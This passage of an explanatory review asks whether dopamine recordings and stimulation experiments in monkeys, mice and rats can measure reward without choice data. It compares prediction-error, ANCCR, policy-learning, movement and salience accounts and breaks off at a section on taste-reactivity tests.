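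If the two rankings conflicted, Caplin and Dean could readily accept that the dopamine number isn't utility. They expect dopamine to be only one component of learning and choice, and they cite research on habits that may depend on other systems. Anyone who instead called the choice a mistake, on the grounds that reward is whatever drives learning, would need evidence that the animal learns from this dopamine signal. Recordings can't provide that evidence, however consistent they are. Hart makes the same point about his own results and says that researchers would have to silence or boost the neurons to find out.

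Caplin and Dean don't claim to have settled whether the numbers are "rewards" and "beliefs" in the usual sense of the words. Dean raises this question and suggests comparing the numbers with behaviour or with events that are obviously rewarding. Comparing them with behaviour would give up much of the method's independence from choice, at least if the behaviour is choice.

*Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty* (Bucher, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to infer people's preferences and beliefs from activity in the striatum and, separately, from their stated valuations, then check whether the two sets agree. Participants watch a wheel of fortune that gradually reveals their chance of winning $25 or $50. At a random moment, they state what chance of winning $50 would be just as good as the current gamble. In a pilot with 55 people and no scanner, the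 stated valuations closely followed the true odds. Agreement between the brain data and the stated valuations would strengthen the case for calling the neural quantity "reward", but if they disagree, the axioms offer no way to decide which is mistaken.

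## Rival explanations of the dopamine recordings

Several theories without a reward prediction error also predict the pattern that Schultz and colleagues found in monkeys, in which dopamine responses move from the juice to the light and dip when the juice doesn't come. If one of these theories is right, correcting a dopamine recording for the animal's expectations won't recover the reward, r, because the signal isn't r plus a change in expected reward.

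### Looking back from a reward to its cause

A temporal-difference learner works forwards, predicting juice from the light. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn backwards. After receiving something important, an animal searches its memory for what came before it. Important events are much rarer than sights and sounds, so this takes less work than forecasting from every cue. They call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

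Suppose the monkey sees the light and gets its juice while a noisy fan switches on and off at random. The model then works as follows:

1. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time.
2. When the juice arrives, the model compares the strength of each trace with its average strength over all moments, a subtraction set out in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. If the light's trace is 0.8 when juice arrives and 0.1 on average, the difference is 0.7. The fan's trace is no stronger at the juice than at other times, so its difference is zero.
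3. The model turns "how often did the light come before juice?" into "how often will juice follow the light?" by multiplying the first quantity by the frequency of juice divided by the frequency of the light. If the light preceded every drop but came on twice as often as juice arrived, the answer is 1 × ½, or 50%.
4. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the light counts as a cause of juice. It is now important in its own right, so the monkey will look for causes of the light too.

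In this theory, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for its cause to be worth learning. After training, the light triggers a burst, and the juice triggers a smaller one because the light already accounts for the juice. Simulations of the model also reproduce Kamin's finding about redundant cues.

### Eleven tests in mice

The two theories predict similar dopamine responses in most experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. They used mice that made no choices and measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where prediction errors had the strongest support. All eleven results matched ANCCR's predictions.

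| What the mice experienced | Prediction from standard temporal-difference models | Prediction from ANCCR, and result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sugar water at random times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows |
| 2. The same, comparing short and long waits | Smaller response after a longer wait | Larger response after a longer wait |
| 3. A tone, then sugar 3 seconds later | Dopamine response to the tone develops together with licking | Dopamine response comes well before licking |
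| 4. The delay lengthens to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little change |
| 5. The same, at the old delivery time | Dopamine dips | No dip |
| 6. The tone continues but sugar stops | Response to the tone disappears as licking stops | Response outlasts licking |
| 7. Extra sugar arrives without the tone | No change in response to the tone | Response falls |
| 8. A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dip at the second tone | Smaller but positive response |
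| 9. Early training with a tone and sugar | Response moves backwards from sugar to tone | Response grows at the tone |
| 10. Two tones in sequence, then sugar | Response develops to the later tone first | Responses to both develop together, then separate |
| 11. The same, with dopamine neurons inhibited from the second tone until the sugar | No learning | Mice still learn |

The first test is the most relevant to measuring reward. Mice with no experience of experiments received a drop of sugar water every 12 seconds on average. Their dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse before levelling off, whereas a prediction error should be largest at the first drop, when the mouse expects nothing. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth didn't come from slowly discovering that they liked sugar. ANCCR predicts the growth because, in that model, the response depends on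 the mouse's running estimates of how often sugar comes, which start near zero.

Stauffer and colleagues used unexpected juice because they reasoned that δ would then be close to r. If ANCCR is right, the first few responses are too small to reflect the juice's full value. But the theory has its own reward-like quantity, "incentive value", which the modeller supplies, and the response to unannounced sugar eventually settles near it. Measuring responses to unexpected rewards could therefore still work in experienced animals. A more serious problem is that punishments also count as important events in ANCCR, so a large response wouldn't show whether the event was good or bad. Researchers would have to learn that from something else, such as licking or freezing, though neither requires a choice.

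Other laboratories don't always find the same patterns. The ninth result conflicts with the gradual backward shift that Amo and colleagues reported in 2022.

### Learning more from rarer rewards

The light-and-juice example of temporal-difference learning used a fixed learning rate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that how much mice learn from each reward depends on the time since the last one. In each trial, the mice heard a brief tone and then received sugar water. They began to lick in anticipation after 94 trials on average when trials were about 60 seconds apart, but after only 8.8 when trials were 600 seconds apart.

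Mice needed 176 trials with 30-second gaps and 16.7 trials with 300-second gaps. In each of the four groups, multiplying the number of trials by the gap gives about an hour and a half of training. Removing nine trials out of ten therefore didn't delay learning. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with 60-second gaps and 3.6 trials with 600-second gaps. The rule failed at one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

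In those groups, sugar followed every tone, so the time between tones equalled the time between rewards. To separate the two, Burke and colleagues kept the tones about a minute apart but gave sugar after only half of them. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that got sugar every time. So the time between rewards, not between tones, sets the learning rate.

ANCCR explains this because it updates the association only when a reward arrives. To judge whether the tone precedes sugar unusually often, the animal must compare how often the tone precedes rewards with how often it occurs overall in the same period. If rewards come a tenth as often, each must count ten times as much to cover that period. The temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested could learn somewhat faster with longer gaps, but it didn't reproduce the rule. When they added the rule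 by hand, the model approximately fitted the licking, but they object that nothing in the theory justifies adding it.

Two of the ten mice that got sugar half the time never learned to lick at the tone, but they still developed dopamine responses to it. Anyone judging by licking alone would have concluded that these mice had learned nothing.

The size of the dopamine response, however, depended on the length of the gaps as well as on the sugar. After training with the same tone and sugar, the response to the tone was 31% of the largest response to sugar with 60-second gaps, 47% with 600-second gaps and 98% with one-hour gaps. Prediction-error theory also predicts some increase, since a mouse that seldom gets sugar expects less just before the tone. Either way, comparing the worth of two cues by their dopamine responses requires knowing how often rewards came in each setting.

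Burke and colleagues also gave some mice chocolate milk between the trials with sugar. If all rewards counted together, these mice should have needed about 27 trials to learn about the tone. They needed 12, much closer to the 8.8 needed by mice that got no milk. The brain seems to keep a partly separate record for each kind of reward, at least for this purpose. This doesn't rule out a common scale of worth, but the result would be odd if the learning system received only a single number r.

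### How prediction-error theorists reply

Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests as Jeong and colleagues and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models. His work was unpublished at the time. Paton thought Jeong and colleagues might have refuted one version of the theory but fell "far short" of refuting the whole class of models.

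Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested ANCCR in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. One group then got extra water without warning, while another got the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odour, C. In the first group, both anticipatory licking and the dopamine response to odour A fell. In the second, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell much less.

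Both groups received the same total amount of water, and odour A preceded half of all rewards in each group. ANCCR therefore predicts similar drops in the dopamine response. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the observed difference between the groups.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference through the value of waiting. The error at odour A is the discounted value of the odour minus the value of the moment before it. If extra water may arrive at any second, that moment already has substantial value, so the odour is a smaller improvement. If odour C always announces the extra water, the water is at least one step further away and waiting is worth less. With invented numbers, suppose the odour is worth 0.7, and waiting is worth 0.1 without extra water, 0.4 with unannounced water and 0.2 with announced water. The errors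 are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5.

The explanation depends on how the model represents the interval between trials. A model that didn't represent the interval failed, as did one that timed it perfectly. The best model divided the interval into an early "wait" state and a later state in which the next trial could begin, with the mouse unsure which it was in. This model also explained why mice that got unannounced water stopped licking after an odour that meant no water, then gradually resumed.

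*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by suggesting that mice may treat cues that precede the same reward as partly interchangeable. When odour C announces the extra water, some cue still comes before every reward, which protects what the mouse learned about odour A. Unannounced water gives no such protection. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption that Qian and colleagues didn't include in their simulations.

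The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* raises two further objections to ANCCR. Its author led the group that teleported mice along a virtual corridor, where dopamine also fell briefly after a jump away from the goal, as a prediction error should. Jeong and colleagues reported that ANCCR reproduces this result, but the author examined their code's output and disagrees. The author also argues that ANCCR needs arbitrary assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a reward is omitted after a 90% chance than after a 10% chance.

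Those dips are also hard for standard temporal-difference models to explain. In these models, once a tone has acquired value, missing sugar should immediately produce a negative error. Burke and colleagues found that the response to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without sugar, but the dip appeared only after 107. A model in which mice learn the timing of the sugar separately, and later, might explain the delay.

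### Dopamine as a learning rate

Both ANCCR and temporal-difference learning assume that an animal learns what predicts reward. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose that it can instead adjust its behaviour directly, which computer scientists call policy learning. A mouse that expects water can lick in preparation and so collect the water sooner. In their model, a performance error compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how quickly it was set to do so. The error determines the direction of the change in behaviour, and dopamine determines its size. Roughly:

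change in behaviour = dopamine × performance error

More dopamine therefore means a bigger change, whether that change makes licking more or less likely.

Coddington and colleagues tested whether dopamine simply reinforces whatever an animal has just done. They stimulated mice's dopamine neurons when water arrived, just enough to roughly double the natural response. One group received the stimulation only on trials when they had already been licking, and another only when they hadn't. If dopamine reinforced the preceding action, the first group should have licked more. Instead, they licked less in preparation for the water than unstimulated mice did, while the second group licked more.

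The model predicts this odd result. A mouse that licks in preparation is already close to its best performance, so most errors on those trials come from doing worse than expected. Extra dopamine magnifies the resulting corrections, which reduce licking. When a mouse hasn't prepared, it has more room to do better than expected, and extra dopamine magnifies those improvements.

The groups had only five and six mice. In four other mice that had been licking, stronger and longer stimulation increased licking, as an ordinary reinforcement signal would. The researchers conclude that unusually large bursts act partly as error signals, while bursts of natural size set the learning rate.

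In another experiment, Coddington and colleagues paired a flash of light with dopamine stimulation that matched the size of natural responses. After about 750 trials, the flash produced no dopamine response of its own. Campbell and colleagues used a similar procedure, with odours and stimulation of dopamine fibres, and found a small response. Coddington's team had ten mice in this group and could have missed an effect that small.

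Paton thinks the policy-learning and temporal-difference accounts may both be right, with policy learning more important in areas such as the cerebellum and value learning more important in the striatum. But Coddington and colleagues stimulated the midbrain neurons that supply the striatum and recorded in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum, so this division doesn't explain their results.

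If dopamine is only a learning rate, nobody can read the reward, r, from it, because a burst shows how much the mouse is about to change rather than how good the outcome was. Coddington and colleagues put reward in the performance error by assuming that mice learn to collect water quickly. Researchers can measure collection speed without offering a choice, but speed may be a poor measure of the water's value to the mouse, which might collect a small drop as fast as a large one.

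### Dopamine as a control on movement

An animal that expects juice leans towards the spout, tenses and licks, and these movements change as it learns. Dopamine might follow the movements and only appear to follow reward. Bakhurin and colleagues took this view in 2025, but Liu and colleagues reported in the same year that dopamine changes lasting less than a second do not specify how vigorously animals carry out ongoing actions.

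Correlations support the movement account. Coddington and colleagues found that mice with larger dopamine responses to a tone also licked more during it. The Transmitter describes a 2023 study in which striatal dopamine fluctuated with mice's spontaneous movements without any reward on offer. But when Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at the tone in trained mice, the licking rate on that trial didn't change from 2.3 licks per second. In this task, the dopamine response to the tone apparently reflected what the mice had learned and didn't drive their licking. Coddington and colleagues caution that other tasks may differ, and licking is only one kind of movement.

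Campbell and colleagues saw dopamine responses change in mice that showed no detectable change in movement. This is also evidence against movement as the whole explanation, though a camera may miss a slight shift in posture or muscle tension.

If the movement account is right, reward influences dopamine only by making the animal move, and researchers would have to look for r in whatever causes the movement. Incentive salience is a separate theory, because a reward can attract an animal without making it move.

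Dopamine fluctuations unrelated to movement could also obscure a reward signal. In another 2023 study, Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum rises and falls even when mice sit still, and that these fluctuations overshadow the increase when a reward arrives. Researchers can remove the fluctuations by averaging over many rewards, but Tritsch doubts that the receiving neurons could learn about reward from the fluctuating signal alone.

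### Salience and novelty

On the salience account, dopamine tracks how noticeable or important an event seems. A sudden noise attracts attention even if it predicts nothing, and novel events seem especially important. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues found that new but neutral cues trigger dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice, and that this release fades to baseline as the cues repeat (*Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, 2022). Erin Calipari, one of the researchers, also told The Transmitter that her group had seen dopamine release in response to foot shocks.

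Animals are slower to learn that a cue predicts something if they have already encountered the cue many times with no consequence, an effect called latent inhibition. Kutlu and colleagues found that the dopamine response tracked this effect from trial to trial. By using light to alter the response while the cue was becoming familiar, they could strengthen or weaken later learning. This shows that the response to a neutral cue affects learning and is not just a by-product of surprise.

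A prediction-error theorist could explain the fading response by assuming that animals expect something good from unfamiliar things. Suppose a new tone starts with a value of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error at the tone is 0.45. When nothing follows, the value falls, and the next error is smaller. The same trade-off between reward and starting expectations made Brain A and Brain B indistinguishable. The effect on later learning is harder for the theory to explain. Dudhabhate and Costa write that some findings seem impossible to reconcile with the standard theory, including findings that dopamine controls how readily animals learn about a stimulus. ANCCR can produce latent inhibition, because repeating a cue without reward raises the cue's baseline frequency, so the mouse needs more pairings to conclude that the cue causes sugar.

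Hart's test of the axioms on dopamine release in rats provides some evidence against the version of the salience account in which dopamine reflects only how unlikely an outcome was. But four pellets may be more noticeable than one, and a signal that combined size with surprise could also satisfy the axioms. Comparing rewards with punishments of different sizes would be a better test. If a stronger shock and a larger meal both increase the response, researchers can't use it to infer what the animal wants.

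### Errors about things other than reward

Dopamine might still carry prediction errors, but about more than reward. An animal that expects chocolate milk and gets an equally good drink of another flavour has wrongly predicted the flavour but not the value. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine neurons can respond to such swaps. The title of Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, states the further claim that groups of these neurons signal what was unexpected, not only that something was.

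Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. The animals learned that the cue meant a particular reward was over, but they also connected the cue with that reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons when the cue followed the reward abolished both kinds of learning. Control experiments showed that the cue hadn't become unpleasant or easy to ignore. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal, not a value signal.

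Prediction-error theorists can explain errors about flavour by supposing that the brain keeps a separate value estimate for each kind of reward. Swapping the drinks then produces a positive error for one and a negative error for the other. Separate estimates don't explain learning without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence of such learning, including a 2025 study by Costa and colleagues on errors in the striatum about different kinds of information. They think the standard theory can't explain this learning, though a broader theory of prediction errors could.

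The Transmitter also describes "action prediction errors" in the tail of the striatum, which help support movements unrelated to reward or threat. These errors concern which action the animal takes, not how good the result is. If such a signal strengthens an action merely because the animal has often performed it, the animal could develop a steady preference for that action without any reward. An economist who observed only the animal's choices would then infer a value that the reward system never assigned.

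These findings also create a problem for Schroeder's definition of reward as whatever drives a particular kind of learning, at least if we identify that learning by dopamine release. An unexpected flavour or an unusual movement would then count as a reward. To avoid this, a defender would have to specify which dopamine signals, or which of their effects on learning, concern reward.

### Can prediction-error models fit anything?

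The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, written by the head of the laboratory that proposed ANCCR, argues that researchers have made the prediction-error theory too flexible to refute. The theory doesn't specify which situations an animal tells apart, so a modeller can change those distinctions until the predicted errors match the data. The author's main example is dopamine ramps, which later versions of the theory allow for by adding quite different mechanisms. The author knows of no single version that captures all the findings credited to the versions as a group. The author warns that the field may stagnate if researchers count each success in the group's favour but no failure against it.

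Because r can be calculated from δ and V, a modeller could treat any recording as δ, assume any values V and calculate a reward for each moment. The recording would then be a perfect prediction error for those rewards. The theory can fail only if something outside the recording limits the choice of rewards, such as the assumption that a drop of sugar is worth the same each time.

A modeller could explain the growing dopamine response to unannounced sugar by saying that sugar became more rewarding with experience. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which is evidence against this explanation and is independent of the dopamine recording. Researchers who want to measure the reward r from dopamine need such independent evidence, because otherwise they would be using the same recording to confirm the theory and to measure r.

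The teleportation experiment and tests of Caplin and Dean's axioms both examine features that many versions of the theory share. The axioms don't depend on how the animal divides up situations, and some brain activity violates them. Qian and colleagues reduced the modeller's freedom in another way, by training artificial neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone. The networks reproduced the main dopamine results and developed an internal representation of the waiting period similar to the one the researchers had designed by hand.

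ANCCR has some of the same flexibility, since it has 12 adjustable settings and can now treat cues as interchangeable. But its published version is specific enough that Qian and colleagues found a result it couldn't match. On current evidence, neither theory in its standard form explains all the results. The effects of announced rewards and teleportation are hard to explain with ANCCR, while the growing response to sugar and the effect of time between rewards are hard to explain with temporal-difference learning.

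The theories also differ in what they would let a researcher learn about reward from an animal that makes no choices.

| Theory | What dopamine reports | What would count as the reward signal | Could researchers read it without choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | Reward received plus the change in expected reward | r, after correcting for expectations | In principle, if other evidence fixes the expectations |
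| ANCCR | Whether an event's cause is worth learning | Incentive value, estimated from responses to familiar but unannounced rewards | Partly; other behaviour must separate good events from bad |
| Policy learning | How much to adjust behaviour | The part of the performance error that depends on reward, carried by some other signal | Not from dopamine |
| Movement | Features of the animal's movements | Whatever makes the animal move towards a reward | Not from dopamine |
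| Salience and novelty | How noticeable, important or new an event is | None in dopamine alone | No, since shocks and neutral cues also trigger it |
| General prediction error | A mismatch between any prediction and what happens | The part of the error that concerns reward | Only if researchers can isolate that part |
| Action prediction error | A mismatch between the expected action and the one taken | None | No |

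## Stimulating and silencing dopamine neurons

Researchers find out whether an animal learns from a dopamine signal by producing or suppressing the signal and then testing what the animal has learned.

### Working for brain stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats would repeatedly press a lever to switch on the current. According to *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, stimulating several places in the brain had this effect, and later researchers could disrupt it by blocking dopamine. Schultz adds that many of the effective sites contain dopamine cells or their fibres, and that the rats' attraction to the lever led to the idea of pleasure centres.

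The rats' pressing shows that the stimulation reinforces an action, but not that it feels good. Pressing is also a choice, so if it is our only evidence that the current is rewarding, we are relying on revealed preference, as when we infer that juice is rewarding because an animal chooses it.

Optogenetics can target dopamine neurons alone, whereas an electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) found that stimulation designed to imitate the neurons' natural bursts of firing, which last only about 200 milliseconds, was enough to make mice repeat an action. By contrast, animals learn to avoid a place where these neurons were silenced.

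A mouse might work for stimulation because the stimulation is a reward, or because it falsely signals that things have gone better than expected. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to control what the animal expects.

### Learning about a redundant cue

In Kamin's experiments, an old cue kept rats from learning about a redundant new one, an effect called blocking. If blocking occurs because the expected outcome produces no prediction error, an artificial burst of dopamine when the outcome arrives should restore learning.

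Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, trained rats to visit a port for sugar water whenever they heard a certain sound. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the rats could still get the same sugar water. One group received one second of dopamine neuron stimulation with each delivery of sugar water. A control group received the stimulation between trials. Another control group received the same light pulses in the brain but lacked the gene that makes dopamine neurons respond to them.

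A day later, the researchers presented the flashing light without sugar or stimulation. On the first presentation, rats that had received stimulation with their sugar spent more time at the port than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and the difference between the groups, averaged over three presentations, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

In other rats, the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water. Rats normally lose interest quickly when this happens. Those that received stimulation with the water kept visiting the port, though less than before. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached it faster than the controls. Stimulation had a similar effect when nothing came out of the port.

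The theory also predicts that silencing dopamine neurons will act like a disappointment, and Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments that found this. One, by Chun Yun Chang and colleagues in 2016, adapted a procedure called over-expectation. If a rat learns separately that a tone and a light each predict food, it expects extra food when they appear together. When only the usual amount comes, its response to each cue weakens. Chang and colleagues replaced this shortfall with a brief pause in dopamine firing at the time of the food, and the rats' responses weakened in the same way.

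This is hard to explain if dopamine only makes events more noticeable. Silencing the neurons should then have slowed learning, but the rats shouldn't have learned to expect less.

### Reward or error?

Steinberg and colleagues' result has two possible explanations. The stimulation may have acted as an error, or it may have acted as extra reward, which caused a real error because the rats got more than the sound had led them to expect. Continuing the stimulation for long enough should distinguish them. An animal can learn to expect a reward, so the error the reward causes should shrink, but an error imposed on the dopamine neurons from outside might never shrink, however well the animal knows it is coming.

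Suppose a rat fully expects food worth 1, so V = 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The researcher then adds stimulation of strength 0.5 to every delivery. The error is 1 + 0.5 − V if the stimulation acts as reward, but 0.5 every time if it overrides the brain's own calculation.

| Trial | Error if stimulation is reward | Value afterwards | Error if stimulation overrides the error | Value afterwards |
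|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

In the first case the value settles at 1.5. In the second it grows without limit.

This contrast depends on the assumption that the stimulation overrides the brain's own error. If the stimulation were merely added to that error, the total would be (1 − V) + 0.5, which is the same as (1 + 0.5) − V, the error for a reward of 1.5. Once the value reached 1.5, the natural error would be −0.5 and would cancel the stimulation. The rat would then learn the same thing whether the stimulation acted as a reward or as an added error. The two explanations differ only to the extent that the natural dip in dopamine is too small to offset the stimulation, which is plausible because dopamine neurons have little room to slow their firing. If the dip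 could go no lower than −0.2, the total error would never fall below 0.3, and the value would keep growing by at least 0.15 per trial.

Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, used blocking to test this. They first confirmed in 15 rats that stimulation restores learning about a redundant cue when it begins only after that cue has been added. Both explanations predict this. In a second experiment, with 36 rats, they gave the main group stimulation from the start:

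1. The rats learned that cue A led to food and cue B led to nothing. The main group received stimulation with the food.
2. A new cue, X, appeared together with A, and another, Z, appeared together with B. Food followed both pairs. The main group again received stimulation with the food that followed A and X.
3. The researchers presented X and Z separately and measured how long the rats spent at the food port.

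If stimulation acts as reward, the main group should already expect it after A, so A should block learning about X. If stimulation imposes an error, the rats should learn about X. Either way, rats should learn about Z, because B had never predicted food.

The main group learned about X. The share of time these rats spent at the port differed by less than half a percentage point between X and Z. In each of three control groups, the share was at least 10 percentage points lower during X than during Z. One control group had no light-sensitive neurons, and another received its stimulation between trials. The third received stimulation with food only when B and Z came before it.

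Usypchuk and colleagues conclude that the stimulation produced an error, not a reward. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, drew the same conclusion from a then-new study. The main comparison is good evidence that rats don't learn to discount the stimulation as they would extra food. This depends on the first stage having been long enough for them to do so, but even if it wasn't, a small leftover error would probably not have made X as effective as Z.

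One supporting argument is weaker. Rats that received stimulation after B and Z responded no more to Z than the other groups did, which Usypchuk and colleagues take as evidence that stimulation doesn't make food more valuable. But by the arithmetic above, an extra error should also have strengthened the response to Z. Perhaps the rats' responding was already near its maximum, in which case this comparison can't distinguish between the explanations.

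### Why learned value doesn't grow without limit

If stimulation imposes a constant error, a rat that works for even weak stimulation should value it more after each delivery, until it works as hard as it can. Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues looked for this growth and didn't find it (*Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*).

The researchers expected rats to work harder and harder for stimulation by light, but not for electrical stimulation. Dopamine fibres are thin and hard to excite with an electrode, and the fibres that make electrical stimulation rewarding seem to be of a more excitable type. The current might therefore feed into r, the reward signal from which the brain subtracts its prediction. Electrical stimulation also competes and combines with the rewarding effect of sugar in the mouth, as one would expect if both contributed to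 the same quantity. If the current does feed into r, rats should learn to predict the stimulation, so the dopamine response would fade and they would work at a steady rate. Light acts directly on the dopamine neurons, so prediction could not reduce their response, and the rats' effort should keep rising.

Shizgal and colleagues found that rats worked steadily for both electrical stimulation (26 rats) and light (nine rats), at a rate that depended on the strength of the stimulation. Dopamine release didn't fade in either case. Something therefore kept the rats' behaviour stable even though a supposed error signal kept arriving. The evidence about dopamine is weaker than the evidence about behaviour, because the researchers measured both at once in only two rats.

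Peter Dayan, one of the theorists behind the original dopamine hypothesis, suggested an explanation to Shizgal and colleagues. When the animal expects the stimulation, dopamine neurons that it doesn't reach might fire less, so that the total signal averages out to zero. This would be the same cancelling dip, but in other cells. Shizgal and colleagues reply that dopamine neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, so several would have to fall silent to offset each stimulated one. Electrical stimulation excites a huge number of dopamine neurons on both sides of the brain, so there might not be enough unstimulated ones left to offset them. They still think the idea deserves a proper test.

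Dayan's explanation also fits poorly with the blocking experiment. If unstimulated neurons had cancelled the signal, the rats should have learned little about X.

A small amount of forgetting could reconcile the two sets of results. Suppose the stimulation adds 0.25 to the learned value on each trial, as in the table, but the rat also loses a tenth of that value between trials. Gains and losses then balance at a value of 2.5, or at 5 if the stimulation is twice as strong. The rat would work steadily and respond to differences in stimulation strength, while dopamine release would continue and the rat could still learn about new cues from it. Neither group tested this. If it is right, the value an animal eventually learns depends on both the strength of the signal and how fast the animal forgets, so researchers couldn't infer the signal's strength from the learned value, or the reverse, without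 measuring forgetting.

Usypchuk and colleagues suggest another possibility, that stimulation acts as an error signal when cues predict food and as a reward when animals work for it. They acknowledge that different groups of dopamine neurons might carry the two signals, which their experiment can't rule out because the light excited these neurons indiscriminately.

### Teaching animals about events that have no value

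All of these experiments used food, sugar or stimulation that the animals worked for. In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested whether dopamine could also make rats learn about neutral events. The rats first learned that one neutral cue, A, was followed by another, X. Then a new cue, C, appeared together with A, and X followed as before. Because A already predicted X, the rats would normally have learned little about C. The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons when X began.

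The experimenters paired X with food only later. When they then presented C by itself, rats that had received the stimulation went to look for food. C had never come before food, so these rats must have learned that C led to X and combined this with their later learning that X led to food. In a related experiment, silencing dopamine neurons impaired this kind of learning.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three further experiments, with and without reward, that address whether the stimulation had simply made C attractive. "Model-free" learning stores how good a cue is but not what it leads to. In each experiment, the cues before the stimulation did not acquire value. Instead, the rats connected them with whatever came next, whether food or another neutral cue.

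Natural dopamine signals show a similar pattern. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in two parts of the striatum while rats learned about neutral cues and then about reward. Release tracked errors in predicting both the cues and the reward.

Given these findings, the rats in Steinberg and colleagues' earlier experiments may have gone to the port when they saw the flashing light because they had learned that it meant sugar water, not that the light itself had value. Both kinds of learning would produce the same visits. A dopamine signal can therefore be enough for learning without being a measure of reward.

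In some cases, stimulating dopamine neurons does seem to involve value. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, two cues predicted the same liquid reward, but one also predicted stimulation. The monkeys' dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to that cue. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that the monkeys also learned to prefer it within about 25 repetitions. Knowing what each cue led to would give a monkey no reason to prefer one, unless the stimulation itself was worth having.

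### Which of the three demands stimulation meets

Many of these experiments meet the first requirement for a choice-free measure, which is that the agent makes no choice during the measurement. Usypchuk and colleagues' rats got food regardless of what they did. Steinberg and colleagues' rats had to visit the port to get theirs, which is a small departure from the requirement.

The second demand is that the calibration use no choice data. Researchers measure the strength of stimulation in pulses of light, not units of reward. Campbell and colleagues matched their stimulation to a drop of water without using choices, but many researchers rely on choices to make the conversion. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, let mice choose between actions that might bring dopamine stimulation paired with a sound.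 The stimulation was enough to produce activity in the striatum that tracked the value of each action. But the researchers estimated those values with a model of the mice's behaviour in the same task, so the result can't be used to check the choices.

Blocking could in principle provide a scale that doesn't require choices. Giving more food than usual also restores learning about a redundant cue, so a researcher could look for the strength of stimulation that restores as much learning as one extra pellet. But Dudhabhate and Costa point out that changing the food's sensory properties restores learning too, so a researcher would have to show that the animals learned because the outcome was better, not just because it was different.

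Any such scale would still depend on behaviour, because researchers infer what a rat has learned from how long it waits at the port. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) that dopamine also drives the response itself. Steinberg and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by testing the rats' response to the flashing light without stimulation. But if the light had come to trigger a natural dopamine response, that response could have made the rats more eager without any difference in what they expected.

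The third demand is that the measurement could show that a choice went against the agent's own reward. The rats that kept visiting the port for plain water seem to be a promising case, but their behaviour and dopamine signal are the same under two interpretations. If the stimulation imposed a false error, the rats had learned to overrate the water, and their visits were a mistake the researchers caused. If the stimulation was itself a reward, water with stimulation was worth a visit, and the rats made no mistake while the stimulation lasted.

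Steinberg and colleagues tested whether stimulation makes a drink more rewarding. They paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that rats liked equally, and afterwards the rats still drank equal amounts of both. This suggests that the stimulation had not raised the drink's value, although a flavour is also a cue, and one might expect an artificial prediction error to make that cue more attractive. However, the researchers measured value by letting the rats choose what to drink, so the test was not independent of choice.

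## Wanting and liking: taste reactions and incentive salience

Researchers can assess how much a rat likes a drink without offering it a choice. They put the drink straight into the rat's mouth and film its reaction. This taste-reactivity test is the main way of measuring "liking" in animals.

### How the taste-reactivity test works

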